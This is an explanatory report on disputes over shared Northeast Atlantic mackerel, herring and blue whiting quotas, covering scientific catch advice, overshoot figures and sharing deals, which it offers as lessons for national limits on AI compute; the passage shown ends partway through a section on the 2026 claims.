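# Lessons from shared fishery quota disputes for coordinating national limits on AI

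## How do countries share a fish stock, and what would a limit on AI be?

A fish stock is a population of one species that scientists assess and governments manage as a single unit. Some stocks migrate across borders, and the countries along their route have to settle how much to catch and who may catch it. Three such stocks dominate fishing in the Northeast Atlantic: mackerel, blue whiting, and the herring that spawns off Norway each spring. Together they yield over three million tonnes a year, according to the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters. In most years since 2010, the countries that share these stocks have together caught more than scientists advised, because they could not agree how to divide the catch.

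Some researchers have proposed that governments also agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), for instance by capping the computing power used for it. Governments have little experience with limits of this kind, but they have decades of experience with fishing agreements, and yearly figures show how much they promised to catch and how much their fleets caught.

### The states, their waters and the law

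Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country may claim an exclusive economic zone reaching up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from its coast. Inside that zone, it has sovereign rights over natural resources, including fish (UK government, *Fishing Area*, 2025). Beyond it lie the high seas, where no country has jurisdiction. All three stocks are straddling stocks, meaning that they pass through several countries' zones and the high seas, according to a review of their management by the consultancy ABPmer (2023).

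A coastal state for a shared stock is one whose waters the stock passes through. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists six for mackerel: Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and the European Union, which negotiates for its member countries. The Faroe Islands and Greenland belong to the Kingdom of Denmark but govern themselves, are outside the EU and run their own fisheries. Russia catches mackerel on the high seas but is not a coastal state for it. The coastal states for the herring are Russia, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and the UK, while the EU and Greenland attend the herring talks as observers. The list can change when the fish move. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Holy mackerel, what a food fight!*, only Norway, the EU and the Faroe Islands originally set the mackerel quotas, but the stock then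 spread north and west, and in 2007 Icelandic boats began fishing it in Icelandic waters.

The Convention's one short provision on stocks that cross from one zone into another, Article 63(1), requires the states concerned to "seek" to agree on measures to conserve and develop the stock. Van Houtte (2002), in *Legal Aspects in the Management of Shared Fish Stocks*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reads this as a duty to negotiate but not to reach agreement. Van Houtte quotes the legal scholar William Burke, who found the obligation hardly "awesome, imposing, or, even, perhaps, very consequential". If talks fail, each state manages the part of the stock inside its own zone. The Convention also has no rule for dividing the catch.

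The duty to negotiate over a shared stock may be a little stronger than it sounds. The International Court of Justice held, in a case about maritime boundaries, that a state under a duty to negotiate must do so meaningfully, and that insisting on its own position without contemplating any change breaches that duty. *The scope of obligations in Article 63(1) of UNCLOS* (2025), a chapter in a book on fisheries law, derives concrete duties from the article to exchange information, consult the other states and bargain in good faith. A tribunal could review whether a state had done these things, but a breach would generally be hard to prove. Even if a tribunal found one, UNCLOS has no formula for dividing the fish.

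### The scientists' advice

The yearly cycle begins with the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental science organisation in Copenhagen. ICES gives advice on request but has no power over anyone's fishing. Its regular clients include NEAFC and all six mackerel coastal states. For mackerel, its scientists combine catch figures, an egg survey every three years, a yearly summer survey at sea and data from tagged fish. They use a statistical model to estimate the spawning stock, which is the total weight of fish old enough to breed. ICES then publishes a recommended catch for the following year, in recent years on 30 September.

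ICES uses reference points to turn an estimate of the stock into a recommended catch. These are fixed markers for how much fish there should be and how hard fleets may fish. They aim for maximum sustainable yield (MSY), which *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026) defines as the largest catch that fleets can take over time without preventing a stock from replenishing itself. Catching much less wastes fish from the fishing industry's point of view, while catching much more leaves too few adults to replace the fish caught. The values below come from ICES's advice for 2026, *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025).

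| Marker | Plain meaning | Value for mackerel |
|---|---|---|
| Blim | The danger line: below it, the stock may produce too few young | 3.07 million tonnes |
| MSY Btrigger | The warning line, about a third higher to allow for error in the estimate: below it, fleets should ease off | 4.12 million tonnes |
| FMSY | The fishing rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield over the long run | 0.191 |

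The fishing rate, F, measures how fast fishing removes fish. At a rate of 0.191, fleets would take about 17 of every 100 adult fish in a year if no fish died from other causes.

In 2025 the spawning stock was an estimated 2.74 million tonnes, below both lines. When a stock is below the warning line, a common rule is to lower the fishing rate in proportion. The stock was at 66.5% of the warning line (2.74 ÷ 4.12), so the rule lowers the rate from 0.191 to 0.127. ICES calculated that the lower rate would produce a catch of 299,010 tonnes in 2026, compared with 435,390 tonnes at the full rate.

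ICES advised a smaller catch than either. Because the stock had fallen below the danger line, ICES advised 174,357 tonnes, the catch that would give the stock an even chance of recovering above that line by 2027. It estimated a 39% chance that the stock would still be below the line even with no fishing. A year later, with the spawning stock back above the precautionary limit, ICES raised its advice for 2027 to just under 352,000 tonnes, as Jonassen reported. Although the advice had doubled, following it still meant catching 11% less, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026), because the fleets had been catching far more than ICES advised.

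### The total, the shares and the quotas

The coastal states meet in October, often in London, after they receive the new advice. They have to agree on the total allowable catch (TAC), which is the tonnage that all fleets together may take from the stock in the coming year. They also have to agree on the sharing formula, the percentages by which they divide that total. Each state's quota is its percentage times the total.

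The herring talks of October 2025 stopped halfway. As the record in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* shows, the five coastal states agreed that catches in 2026 should not exceed 533,914 tonnes, in line with the advice from ICES. They even have a shared rule for how hard to fish. While the spawning stock is above the warning line, they aim for a rate of 0.14, and if it falls below the danger line they drop to 0.05. In between, the rate slides down in a straight line:

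F = 0.05 + (0.14 − 0.05) × (spawning stock − Blim) ÷ (Btrigger − Blim)

While the stock is healthy, the rule also keeps the total from falling by more than 20% or rising by more than 25% from one year to the next. The five delegations had no formula for sharing that total. They said they were willing to keep working on one, and each state set its own quota.

A unilateral quota is a catch limit that a state sets for its own fleet without the other states' agreement. For the 2023 herring season, European Commission tables list unilateral quotas of 388,490 tonnes for Norway, 112,713 for the Faroe Islands, 92,421 for Iceland and 65,532 for Russia. Setting such a quota is not in itself illegal. When talks fail, the law of the sea leaves each state in charge of its own zone, subject to a general duty not to endanger the stock by overfishing. But nothing ensures that the separate quotas add up to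 the total that the same states have just endorsed. The overshoot is the amount by which their sum exceeds the advised catch. The herring delegations seem to have been well aware of this problem, since they put on record that setting unilateral quotas for 2026 did not mean accepting the size of one another's quotas.

For mackerel, by contrast, four of the six coastal states agreed on both a total and shares, signing the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* (2025) on 15 December 2025. After some swaps among themselves, the UK took 30.55%, Norway 26.40%, the Faroe Islands 12.00% and Iceland 10.50%. They set the total at 299,010 tonnes, the figure from the proportional rule above, rather than the 174,357 tonnes that ICES had advised. This gave the UK a quota of about 91,350 tonnes.

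The four shares add up to 79.45%, leaving about a fifth for everyone else, including the EU and Greenland, which had not signed. This is a partial agreement, a deal among only some of the states that use a resource, and it binds only the states that signed it. It also carries less weight with the scientists. When the four asked ICES to test a permanent version of their rule, ICES agreed to run the calculations but said that its headline advice would not change, because the request did not come from all the relevant managers of the stock.

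### The limits of NEAFC

NEAFC has the membership, area and legal authority that a body would seem to need to settle these disputes. *Submission by the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission* (2025), made to the United Nations, lists its members as the EU, Iceland, Norway, Russia, the UK, and Denmark on behalf of the Faroe Islands and Greenland, so every party to the mackerel and herring disputes has a seat. NEAFC's convention covers the ocean from the southern tip of Greenland to the Barents Sea and from the North Pole to Portugal, and its recommendations are legally binding.

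NEAFC's control scheme covers only the waters beyond its members' own fisheries jurisdiction, according to the European Union law that puts the scheme into effect for European boats. ICES estimates that fleets took only 25% of the mackerel catch in NEAFC's areas in 2023 and 14% in 2024. A member can also escape a recommendation by objecting to it. NEAFC told the United Nations that one member is not bound by its newer rules on moving fish between ships at sea, and that this weakens its control of the practice.

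A 2026 dispute over mackerel shows both limits. After Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, the other NEAFC members capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, according to a European Commission release that Perishable News carried as *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Russia objected, but the measure took effect on 28 August, as Baird Maritime reported in *New measures in place to curb Russian mackerel fishing in North-East Atlantic* (2026). It works mainly by restricting the other members, for example by forbidding them to refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap. The EU, the UK and Iceland decided to apply the restrictions in their own waters too, but the European Commission could only call on the rest to do the same.

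Critics in Mongabay's *Leaders fail to address overfishing near Europe at fraught international meeting* (2024) say that a structure that leaves the main decisions to states acting alone or in closed side meetings "neuters" NEAFC. Giving NEAFC stronger powers would require the consent of the same governments that now decide for themselves, and no other institution has the authority to impose a division of the stock on them.

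### Compute caps and safety commitments

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data until the model performs well. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and then to run it for users. One can count it in chips, the specialised processors that do the calculations, or in operations, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication). The number of operations depends on how many chips are used, how fast they are and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a thousand of them running at full speed for just under twelve days would reach 10^24 FLOP.

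Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* why people who want to limit AI focus on compute. AI systems improve through more chips and better algorithms. Anyone can copy an algorithm without leaving a trace, but chips are physical objects that are expensive and specialised. Frontier training takes thousands of them, and their supply chain is concentrated. Governments therefore have a fair chance of finding existing chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory and inspecting how they are used. Since chips differ in speed, Scher and colleagues count them in H100-equivalents.

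A compute cap limits the computing power that a state, a company or a single training run may use. A cap on each training run, such as the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues suggest, can be the same for everyone, but a cap on a whole country's compute requires deciding how much each country gets. Either kind becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research.

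A ban on certain research, like a safety commitment, governs conduct rather than limiting an amount that the parties must divide. Under a safety commitment, a developer might promise to test each model before release, or a government might promise to make its companies do so. One country's testing doesn't reduce how much another can do, so the parties have no shares to negotiate, though they can still disagree about how strict the tests should be and who pays for them.

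Verification, or checking that the other parties keep the agreement, may be the harder part. For compute, Scher and colleagues would rely on chip tracking, power-consumption data and inspectors with physical access to the machines. For banned research, they fall back on interviews and whistleblowers.

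## How far above the scientific advice did the states fish?

Every autumn, ICES publishes its past advice on mackerel, the quotas that the states declared and its own estimate of the catch, so anyone can check how well the states kept within the limits. The figures below come from its 2025 advice, except those for 2026 and 2027, which come from *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), a summary by Norway's Institute of Marine Research (Havforskningsinstituttet).

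### Mackerel since 2008

| Year | Advice (thousand tonnes) | Sum of quotas (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) | Catch above advice | Spawning stock (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 349–456 | 458 | 635 | 39% | 6.69 |
| 2009 | 443–578 | 605 | 754 | 30% | 8.13 |
| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 | 53% | 8.85 |
| 2011 | 529–672 | 959 | 950 | 41% | 10.50 |
| 2012 | 586–639 | 927 | 900 | 41% | 11.21 |
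| 2013 | 497–542 | 906 | 937 | 73% | 12.32 |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% | 12.86 |
| 2015 | 831–906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% | 12.05 |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% | 11.30 |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% | 9.64 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% | 8.66 |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% | 7.59 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% | 6.39 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% | 6.03 |
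| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% | 5.34 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% | 4.16 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% | 3.17 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (expected) | 31% | 2.74 |
| 2026 | 174 | – | about 400 (expected) | about 130% | 3.2 |
| 2027 | 353 | – | – | – | – |

The fifth column compares the catch with the top of the advised range in years when ICES gave a range. The quota figures for 2008 and 2009 are agreed totals, but the 2009 figure leaves out the separate quotas that Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland set that year. From 2010 there was no agreement among all the states, so the quota figures are the sum of what each state declared, including amounts carried over from the year before.

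ICES reports that catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39% since 2010. This appears to be a simple mean that counts each year equally, since that calculation gives the same number for 2010 to 2024. Over those fifteen years, the fleets caught 15.5 million tonnes in total, 36% more than the 11.4 million advised. The yearly overshoot ranged from 9% to 86%, largely because the advice changed much more than the catch did. For 2018, ICES cut its advice by 36% and the fleets cut their catch by 12%. For 2019, ICES raised its advice by 40%, and the overshoot nearly disappeared.

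The fleets mostly stayed within the quotas their governments had set. From 2010 to 2024 the declared quotas totalled 16.0 million tonnes, slightly more than the catch. The comparison is rough, since the quota figures leave out some fishing in international waters and one country's shortfall can offset another's excess. But it suggests that the overshoot came mainly from governments openly setting quotas that together exceeded the scientific advice, and much less from boats breaking the rules.

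The states fished above the scientific advice even when they had an agreement, though losing it made the overshoot larger. ICES's figures show that catches exceeded the advice every year from 1998 to 2009, by an average of 23%. In 2002 the fleets caught about 89,000 tonnes more than the agreed total. Crews threw back around 24,000 tonnes of that year's catch, and ICES counted another 57,000 tonnes that official reports left out. Since 2010 ICES has added less than 10,000 tonnes a year for such gaps in reporting, and none since 2019.

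With separate quotas, the states also had no way to reduce their catches together as the stock shrank. From 2020 to 2023 the fleets caught just over a million tonnes each year, while the spawning stock fell by about a third. The fishing rate therefore rose from 0.14 in 2020 to 0.27 in 2024, well above ICES's target rate of 0.191.

### Herring and blue whiting

Fleets have also caught more spring-spawning herring, which officials call Atlanto-Scandian herring, than ICES advised. In 2019 they exceeded the advice by 32%. ICES has recently raised its advice because more young fish have joined the stock, and for 2027 it advised 588,004 tonnes, 10% more than for 2026. But the Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC), which advises the European Commission on these fisheries, was worried enough about the excess catches to ask for simulations of their effects. In its *Recommendations on 2026 fishing opportunities*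 (2025), it asked what changes to the herring plan would keep the stock from falling below the danger line.

Blue whiting has the largest advised catch of the three fisheries. ICES cut its advice for the stock by 41%, from 1.45 million tonnes for 2025 to 851,344 tonnes for 2026, according to National Fisherman's *Atlantic mackerel quotas slashed as 2026 catch cuts issued*. *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, from the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries as sustainable, puts the combined overshoot for all three stocks at more than 5.8 million tonnes in eight years. Going by the table above, mackerel accounts for less than a third of that, so herring and blue whiting must make up the rest.

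### The 2026 and 2027 seasons

ICES advised a mackerel catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026. In the autumn of 2025, the EU asked the other members of NEAFC to set a limit in line with that advice, and most refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice*. In December, the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes.

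The Faroese government said this total followed "ICES' Fmsy principle", according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. This is only partly right. The total comes from the proportional rule, but ICES applies a stricter test once a stock is below the danger line. It then allows a catch above zero only if the stock still has a sufficient chance of recovering above the line by the following year, as the Pelagic Advisory Council explained in comments on the trade site FiskerForum. ICES's own catch figure gave the stock an even chance of being above the line in 2027, but at 299,010 tonnes ICES put the risk of the stock still being below it at 57%. The European fishing industry body Europêche called the four states' decision a "huge gamble", according to FiskerForum's *European fishing sector slams Nordic stand on mackerel* (2025).

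The fleets were never likely to stay within the 299,010-tonne total. The four states' shares came to about 237,600 tonnes, which left some 61,400 for everyone else, and Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. That put the quotas over the total even before counting the EU and Greenland. By September 2026, Norway's marine institute expected a catch of around 400,000 tonnes.

The EU had opposed the higher figure but seems to have ended up using it. When the European Commission announced the NEAFC limit on Russian catches, it described Russia's quota as 22.5% of the total allowable catch, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Russia's quota is about 22.6% of 299,010 tonnes, but it would be 39% of the 174,357 tonnes that ICES advised. The NEAFC limit, 1,495 tonnes, is also 0.5% of 299,010 to the nearest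 tonne. The EU's use of the higher figure is inferred from this arithmetic, which does not show the size of the EU's own quota.

ICES's advice of 352,938 tonnes for 2027 can be described as either a doubling or an 11% cut, depending on the baseline. The baseline also affects how the 2026 figures look.

| Catch limit | Against the previous year's advice | Against the previous year's expected catch |
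|---|---|---|
| ICES's advice for 2026: 174,357 tonnes | 70% lower | 77% lower |
| The four states' total for 2026: 299,010 tonnes | 48% lower | 60% lower |
| ICES's advice for 2027: 352,938 tonnes | 102% higher | 11% lower |

The two columns would match if the fleets had caught what ICES advised in the previous year. Each baseline also supports different arguments. The four states announced a 48% reduction in December 2025, but their total was 71% above the new advice. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported that the fishing industry welcomed a doubling in 2026, while the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, called for an 11% cut.

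The coastal states appear not to have agreed on a total for 2027 by early December 2026. In their *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, the four states had hoped to have a long-term plan operating by the autumn 2026 talks. The limits the European Commission proposed in November covered only stocks that the EU manages itself.

### Is the advice a fair yardstick?

Measuring overshoot against the advice makes sense only if the advice is roughly right, and ICES has substantially revised its estimates of the mackerel stock. In 2025 it carried out a benchmark, a thorough review of the data and methods behind an assessment. The most important change was to assume a higher rate of natural mortality, meaning deaths from causes other than fishing. If more mackerel died this way, the stock must have been larger to produce the recorded catches and survey results, so the estimates of its past size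 went up.

The revision raised the estimate for 2014 much more than the estimate for 2024. Under the old method, the spawning stock was a little over 7 million tonnes in 2014 and just under 2.8 million in 2024, according to Nordsøposten's *Den laveste anbefaling for makrelkvote i et årti*. Under the new method, it was 12.9 million and 3.2 million. The estimated decline over the decade therefore rose from about 60% to about 75%.

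Sigurjón Thórðarson, an Icelandic member of parliament and biologist, concluded from this that the states had not overfished mackerel. In FiskerForum's *Re-evaluation indicates mackerel has not been overfished* (2026), he argued that the fleets had left as much as 1.4 million tonnes uncaught at the stock's peak. The stock then shrank anyway, so he thought scientists had greatly overestimated the effect of fishing.

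Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug of Norway's marine institute replied in FiskerForum's *Mackerel indicators point downwards* (2026) that when ICES raised its estimate of the stock, it also lowered the rate at which fleets can safely fish, so a bigger stock in the past does not mean that fleets could have taken more. They blamed the decline from 2013 to 2022 mainly on a shortage of young fish. ICES's figures support this. An average of 18 billion two-year-old mackerel joined the stock each year from 2010 to 2014, but only about 6 billion a year did in the following decade. Johnsen and Salthaug added that the fleets had fished harder than ICES recommended.

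Thórðarson still has a point about the earlier years. In the revised assessment, the fishing rate was below even the lowered safe rate in every year from 2009 to 2021. With hindsight, the advice in those years was too cautious, and catching more than ICES advised did not amount to overfishing. His figure of 1.4 million tonnes looks too high, though, because scaling each year's catch up to the full safe rate gives a gap of at most about 0.8 million tonnes, in 2016. His argument fails from 2022 onwards, when the fishing rate passed the safe rate and kept climbing. The states could not have known in 2015 that a later assessment would find their catches safe, and they kept exceeding the advice after their catches had stopped being safe.

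Scientists have had to correct their advice for other stocks too. PelAC cites western horse mackerel, which ICES had judged to be below its danger line when it advised catching none. A 2024 benchmark put the stock close to the warning line instead. For blue whiting, PelAC found that earlier estimates kept changing as new data came in, a problem known as retrospective bias. It also doubted the latest downward revision, because a key survey was done in very bad weather.

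The Scottish industry had a different complaint about the 2025 advice. Ian Gatt, head of the Scottish Pelagic Fishermen's Association, blamed the 70% cut on "bad assumptions and frankly guesswork", according to The Skipper's *Scottish Mackerel Fishermen & Processors Slam Catch Advice For 2026*. Others in the industry blamed the change of method. ICES attributes the cut to a smaller stock, the stricter rule for a stock below the danger line, and the revised assessment of the stock after the benchmark.

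The cut splits into three roughly equal steps, based on the scenarios that ICES published. Fishing at the full safe rate would have lowered the advice from 576,958 tonnes to 435,390. The proportional rule lowers it further, to 299,010, and the danger-line rule lowers it to 174,357.

The new method also led ICES to raise the warning and danger lines. ICES sets the danger line using years in which a small stock still produced plenty of young fish, so when its estimates of those past stocks rose, the line rose too. The estimate for 2024 rose much less than those for the peak years, so the new method probably explains much of the size of the cut. There was still a case for a cut, since even fishing at the full safe rate would have meant catching 42% less than in 2025. Johnsen and Salthaug also noted that egg surveys, trawl surveys and tagging all showed a clear decline.

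Gatt's charge of guesswork also has some basis. ICES's 95% confidence interval for the 2025 spawning stock is 1.98 to 3.78 million tonnes, which extends from well below the danger line to well above it. Young fish whose numbers ICES had to assume made up more than 40% of the spawning stock it forecast for 2027. PelAC (2026) also complained that two stages of ICES's process had given conflicting recommendations. But not everyone in the industry blamed the scientists. In *Innspill til reguleringen av fisket etter makrell i 2026* (2025), the Norwegian seafood producers' body Sjømat Norge called the low advice a long-predicted result of overfishing without a coastal state agreement, and warned against ignoring it.

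When ICES reported a larger stock in 2026, Gatt said that this "vindicates the decision-making process" behind the higher total (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). This is hard to accept because ICES estimates the spawning stock at spawning time, so a given year's catch has little effect on that year's figure. Its 2025 forecast put the 2026 stock at 2.78 million tonnes with no fishing and 2.65 million if the fleets repeated their 2025 catch. The new estimate is 3.2 million, well above both, so most of the difference must have come from something other than the choice of total. Salthaug attributes the increase to a fair number of two-year-old fish, along with the fleets' halving of their catch. He also warns that the stock is only just above the danger line and, even if the states follow the 2027 advice, has a 33% risk of falling below it again in 2028.

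The new estimate suggests that ICES's forecast was too pessimistic. If the scientists had expected a stock of 3.2 million tonnes, they would probably have advised well over 174,357 tonnes for 2026, and the four states' total might not have looked excessive. But the fleets were on course to catch about 400,000 tonnes, which is more than ICES advises for 2027 even after accounting for the larger stock.

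## Why could the states agree on a total but not on the shares?

The mackerel states have often agreed on a total catch. For 2024, the six coastal states accepted the roughly 739,000 tonnes that ICES had advised. The governments whose fleets fish the stock then declared quotas that added up to 991,000 tonnes.

ICES proposes a total every autumn, and the states could accept it easily because it didn't oblige any particular state to catch less until they had agreed on shares. Shares were harder to agree on because they are percentages of that total, and one state can gain only what the others give up.

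### The sharing deals since 1999

In 1999, the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed to divide the mackerel among themselves. According to *Collapse of cooperation?* (Østhagen, Spijkers and Totland, 2020), the Faroe Islands took about 5%, and Norway and the EU, which then included the UK, took nearly all the rest. Iceland had been asking for recognition as a coastal state, which would have given it a seat at the talks and a claim to a share. Few mackerel entered Icelandic waters at the time, and Norway and the EU refused its request.

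Mackerel live in water between 6 and 15 °C, and around 2006 they began to feed near Iceland in summer as the sea there warmed. Iceland's boats had caught almost no mackerel before then. In 2008 and 2009, they caught more than 100,000 tonnes a year, out of reported catches of 622,000 and 738,000 tonnes for all fleets. The other states offered Iceland less than 2,000 tonnes, about 0.31% of the total. In 2009, Iceland raised its own quota by 6,500%, partly because its starting quota was tiny, and the Faroe Islands raised theirs by 340%. Norway and the EU did not accept Iceland as a coastal state until 2010, when the states no longer had an agreement for it to join.

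In March 2014, while the EU was still barring Faroese mackerel and herring from its market, the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands made a new deal. *Impact of Brexit on EU fishing quotas* (Scholaert, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that they kept 84.4% of the total and set aside 15.6% for states that might sign later. Iceland, Greenland and Russia did not join. Østhagen and colleagues put the new Faroese share at about 15%. That may be a share of the three parties' 84.4%, which would make it about 12.7% of the total.

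The reserve was too small for the states it was meant to attract. Iceland set its own 2014 quota at 147,547 tonnes (IceNews, *Iceland sets mackerel quota*, 2014), between 14.6% and 15.9% of the catch ICES advised for that year. Iceland alone therefore claimed about as much as the three parties had reserved for all the outsiders. By 2020, the states' quotas together exceeded the total by about a fifth.

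Brexit then split one signatory, the EU, into two parties. Under its trade agreement with the UK, the EU handed over part of its mackerel quota in stages between 2021 and 2025. Its share of the combined EU-UK quota for western mackerel, the main part of the stock, fell from 41.7% to 30.8%. The EU and the UK had agreed on their shares, but Norway and the Faroe Islands raised their own for 2021 without the others' agreement, and the 2014 arrangement collapsed.

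On 17 June 2024, the UK, Norway and the Faroe Islands signed a three-year mackerel deal without the EU. Norway's fisheries minister hoped it would "inspire the other parties" to join a comprehensive agreement (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). But the EU dismissed it because, as Scholaert explains, the remaining portion did not reflect the historic shares. In December 2025, Iceland signed its first mackerel-sharing agreement, joining the three in the current four-party deal.

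| Deal | Signatories' shares of the total | Left for others | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Faroe Islands about 5%; EU and Norway nearly all the rest | Very little (Iceland's later offer: 0.31%) | Iceland, Greenland, Russia |
| 2014 | EU, Norway and Faroe Islands: 84.4% together | 15.6% | Iceland, Greenland, Russia |
| 2024 | Norway 31%, UK 27.48%, Faroe Islands 13.35% | 28.17% | EU, Iceland, Greenland, Russia |
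| 2025 | Norway 28.24%, UK 25.36%, Faroe Islands 13.35%, Iceland 12.50% | 20.55% | EU, Greenland, Russia |

From 2025, the UK's share under the 2024 deal rose slightly to 27.83%, which cut the remainder for states outside the deal to 27.82%. Norway and the UK then gave up a combined 5.23 points to let Iceland in, while the Faroe Islands gave up nothing. On paper, this helped the EU, Greenland and Russia, which were still outside. They were left with 20.55% between them, rather than the 15.32% they would have had if Iceland's 12.50% had come entirely from the remainder.

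The 2025 shares in the table are what the four states call coastal state shares. Their net shares, which set the quotas, differ because the states also traded quota with one another. Iceland gave up 2.00 percentage points, Norway 1.84 and the Faroe Islands 1.35, and the UK gained all 5.19, or about 15,500 tonnes in 2026. Norway and the UK signed a separate record on access to fishing grounds for mackerel, which the Scottish Government has published. The other three states seem to have given the UK quota in exchange for the right to fish in its waters.

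### What entitles a state to a share?

The states argue for their shares on three main grounds, and each state tends to prefer the one that gives it the largest share. The first is zonal attachment, the share of a stock found in a state's waters, weighted by the time it spends there. One way to calculate it is to estimate the tonnage in each state's waters every month, then divide the sum of each state's twelve figures by the sum for all the states. If an entire stock spent three months in one state's waters and nine in another's, their shares would be 25% and 75%.

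Zonal attachment favours Iceland, because the fish now feed there, and the UK, whose waters the others are willing to pay to enter. But the calculation depends on which years are included. Norway and the EU saw the move north as an anomaly and expected the mackerel to leave Icelandic waters, so they had reason to want an average over many years. Iceland thought the move was part of a lasting shift in climate, so it considered recent years the most relevant. In 2012, it demanded a share based on an attachment of 16%, while Norway put Iceland's attachment at about 5%. Iceland also stressed that mackerel gained 43% to 55% in weight while in its waters. Counting growth favours the places where fish feed over those where they spawn or spend the winter.

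Dividing the total by track record, meaning each state's past catches, favours states that were fishing before the stock moved, especially Norway and the EU. The EU also divides quotas among its own members this way. When it introduced national quotas in 1983, it gave each country a fixed percentage based on its historical catches, a method it calls relative stability.

Ireland objected at the time that its fishing industry was underdeveloped, so its past catches understated what it might fish in future. Iceland was in a similar position when the mackerel arrived, because it had a large fleet but almost no past mackerel catches. It claimed a history of mackerel fishing anyway, which the Norwegians called "one of the most unfounded claims" ever seen.

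Dividing the quota by economic dependence on fishing would favour the Faroe Islands and Iceland. Østhagen and colleagues cite a thesis in which fishermen made up 16% of the Faroese population, compared with 7% in Iceland. Norway's 9,500 fishers made up 0.36% of its workforce. Fish brought in 22% of Iceland's export revenue. But a region can depend heavily on one species even when its country depends little on fishing. Mackerel made up about 38% of Scottish landings in 2014, worth £195 million, though fishing is a small part of the UK economy.

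EU members also argue about their own rule for dependence on fishing. Under the Hague preferences, Ireland can ask for a minimum quota when the total is very low, which leaves less for the other members. Ireland first received this minimum for western mackerel in 2025, when it got 56% of the EU's quota for that part of the stock. The other members refused for 2026, and Ireland's share went back to 51%.

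The states don't have to choose one of these criteria or say how they have combined them. The four states listed their percentages in the *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* without explaining how they arrived at them. They did commit to supporting the surveys that provide a basis for quota shares, and to updating a report each year on where the mackerel are.

### Why fishing more can strengthen a claim

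If negotiators consider past catches when setting shares, a state has a reason to catch more before they meet. Suppose a state takes 50 tonnes of a yearly catch of 1,000, or 5%. If it raises its catch to 150 tonnes while the others continue as before, it takes 150 out of 1,100, or 13.6%. At the next talks, it can present 13.6% as its normal share and argue that a smaller share would put its crews out of work.

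The mackerel deals fit this pattern. The Faroe Islands had a 5% share before they raised their quota in 2009 and now have 13.35%. Norway and the Faroe Islands raised their shares on their own in 2021, and three years later Norway's partners accepted a 31% share for Norway. Iceland went from an offer of 0.31% to an agreed 12.50%, which is about two-thirds of the way from Norway's estimate of Iceland's zonal attachment to Iceland's own demand.

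Still, the history does not prove that overfishing won states larger shares, because the fish had also moved. Iceland could have won a larger share on zonal attachment alone, even if its boats had not fished before a deal. Russia has large catches but isn't a coastal state. Its 2026 quota was nearly five times its 2004 quota, according to The Brussels Times, and the European Commission says its catch has exceeded 100,000 tonnes a year. Yet none of the deals since 1999 has given Russia a share, and the other NEAFC members have tried to cut its catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. A large catch therefore seems to help a state win a share mainly when the fish are also in its own waters.

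The same worry makes states cautious about accepting a small share, even temporarily. If a state accepts 25% for three years, its rivals may say that it thinks it deserves 25%. The four states dealt with this by writing that the UK's 25.36% is "without prejudice" to the 27.83% it receives under its trade agreement with the EU, meaning that the UK doesn't give up the higher figure by accepting the lower one now.

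The herring states took a similar precaution by recording that setting their own quotas did not mean accepting one another's. But such a clause protects a claim only formally, because negotiators can still start from the last set of numbers. The Faroe Islands' 13.35%, for example, passed unchanged from the 2024 deal to the next one. The four-party deal is also likely to last longer than the word "interim" suggests, since it runs through 2028 and then continues unless one party gives twelve months' notice or all four agree on something else.

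### Adding up the claims for 2026

The EU at first followed the scientific advice. In December 2025, it set a provisional limit of 156,921 tonnes for the first half of 2026, which was 90% of the catch ICES had advised for the whole year, according to World Fishing. It then tried to persuade its neighbours to follow the advice too.

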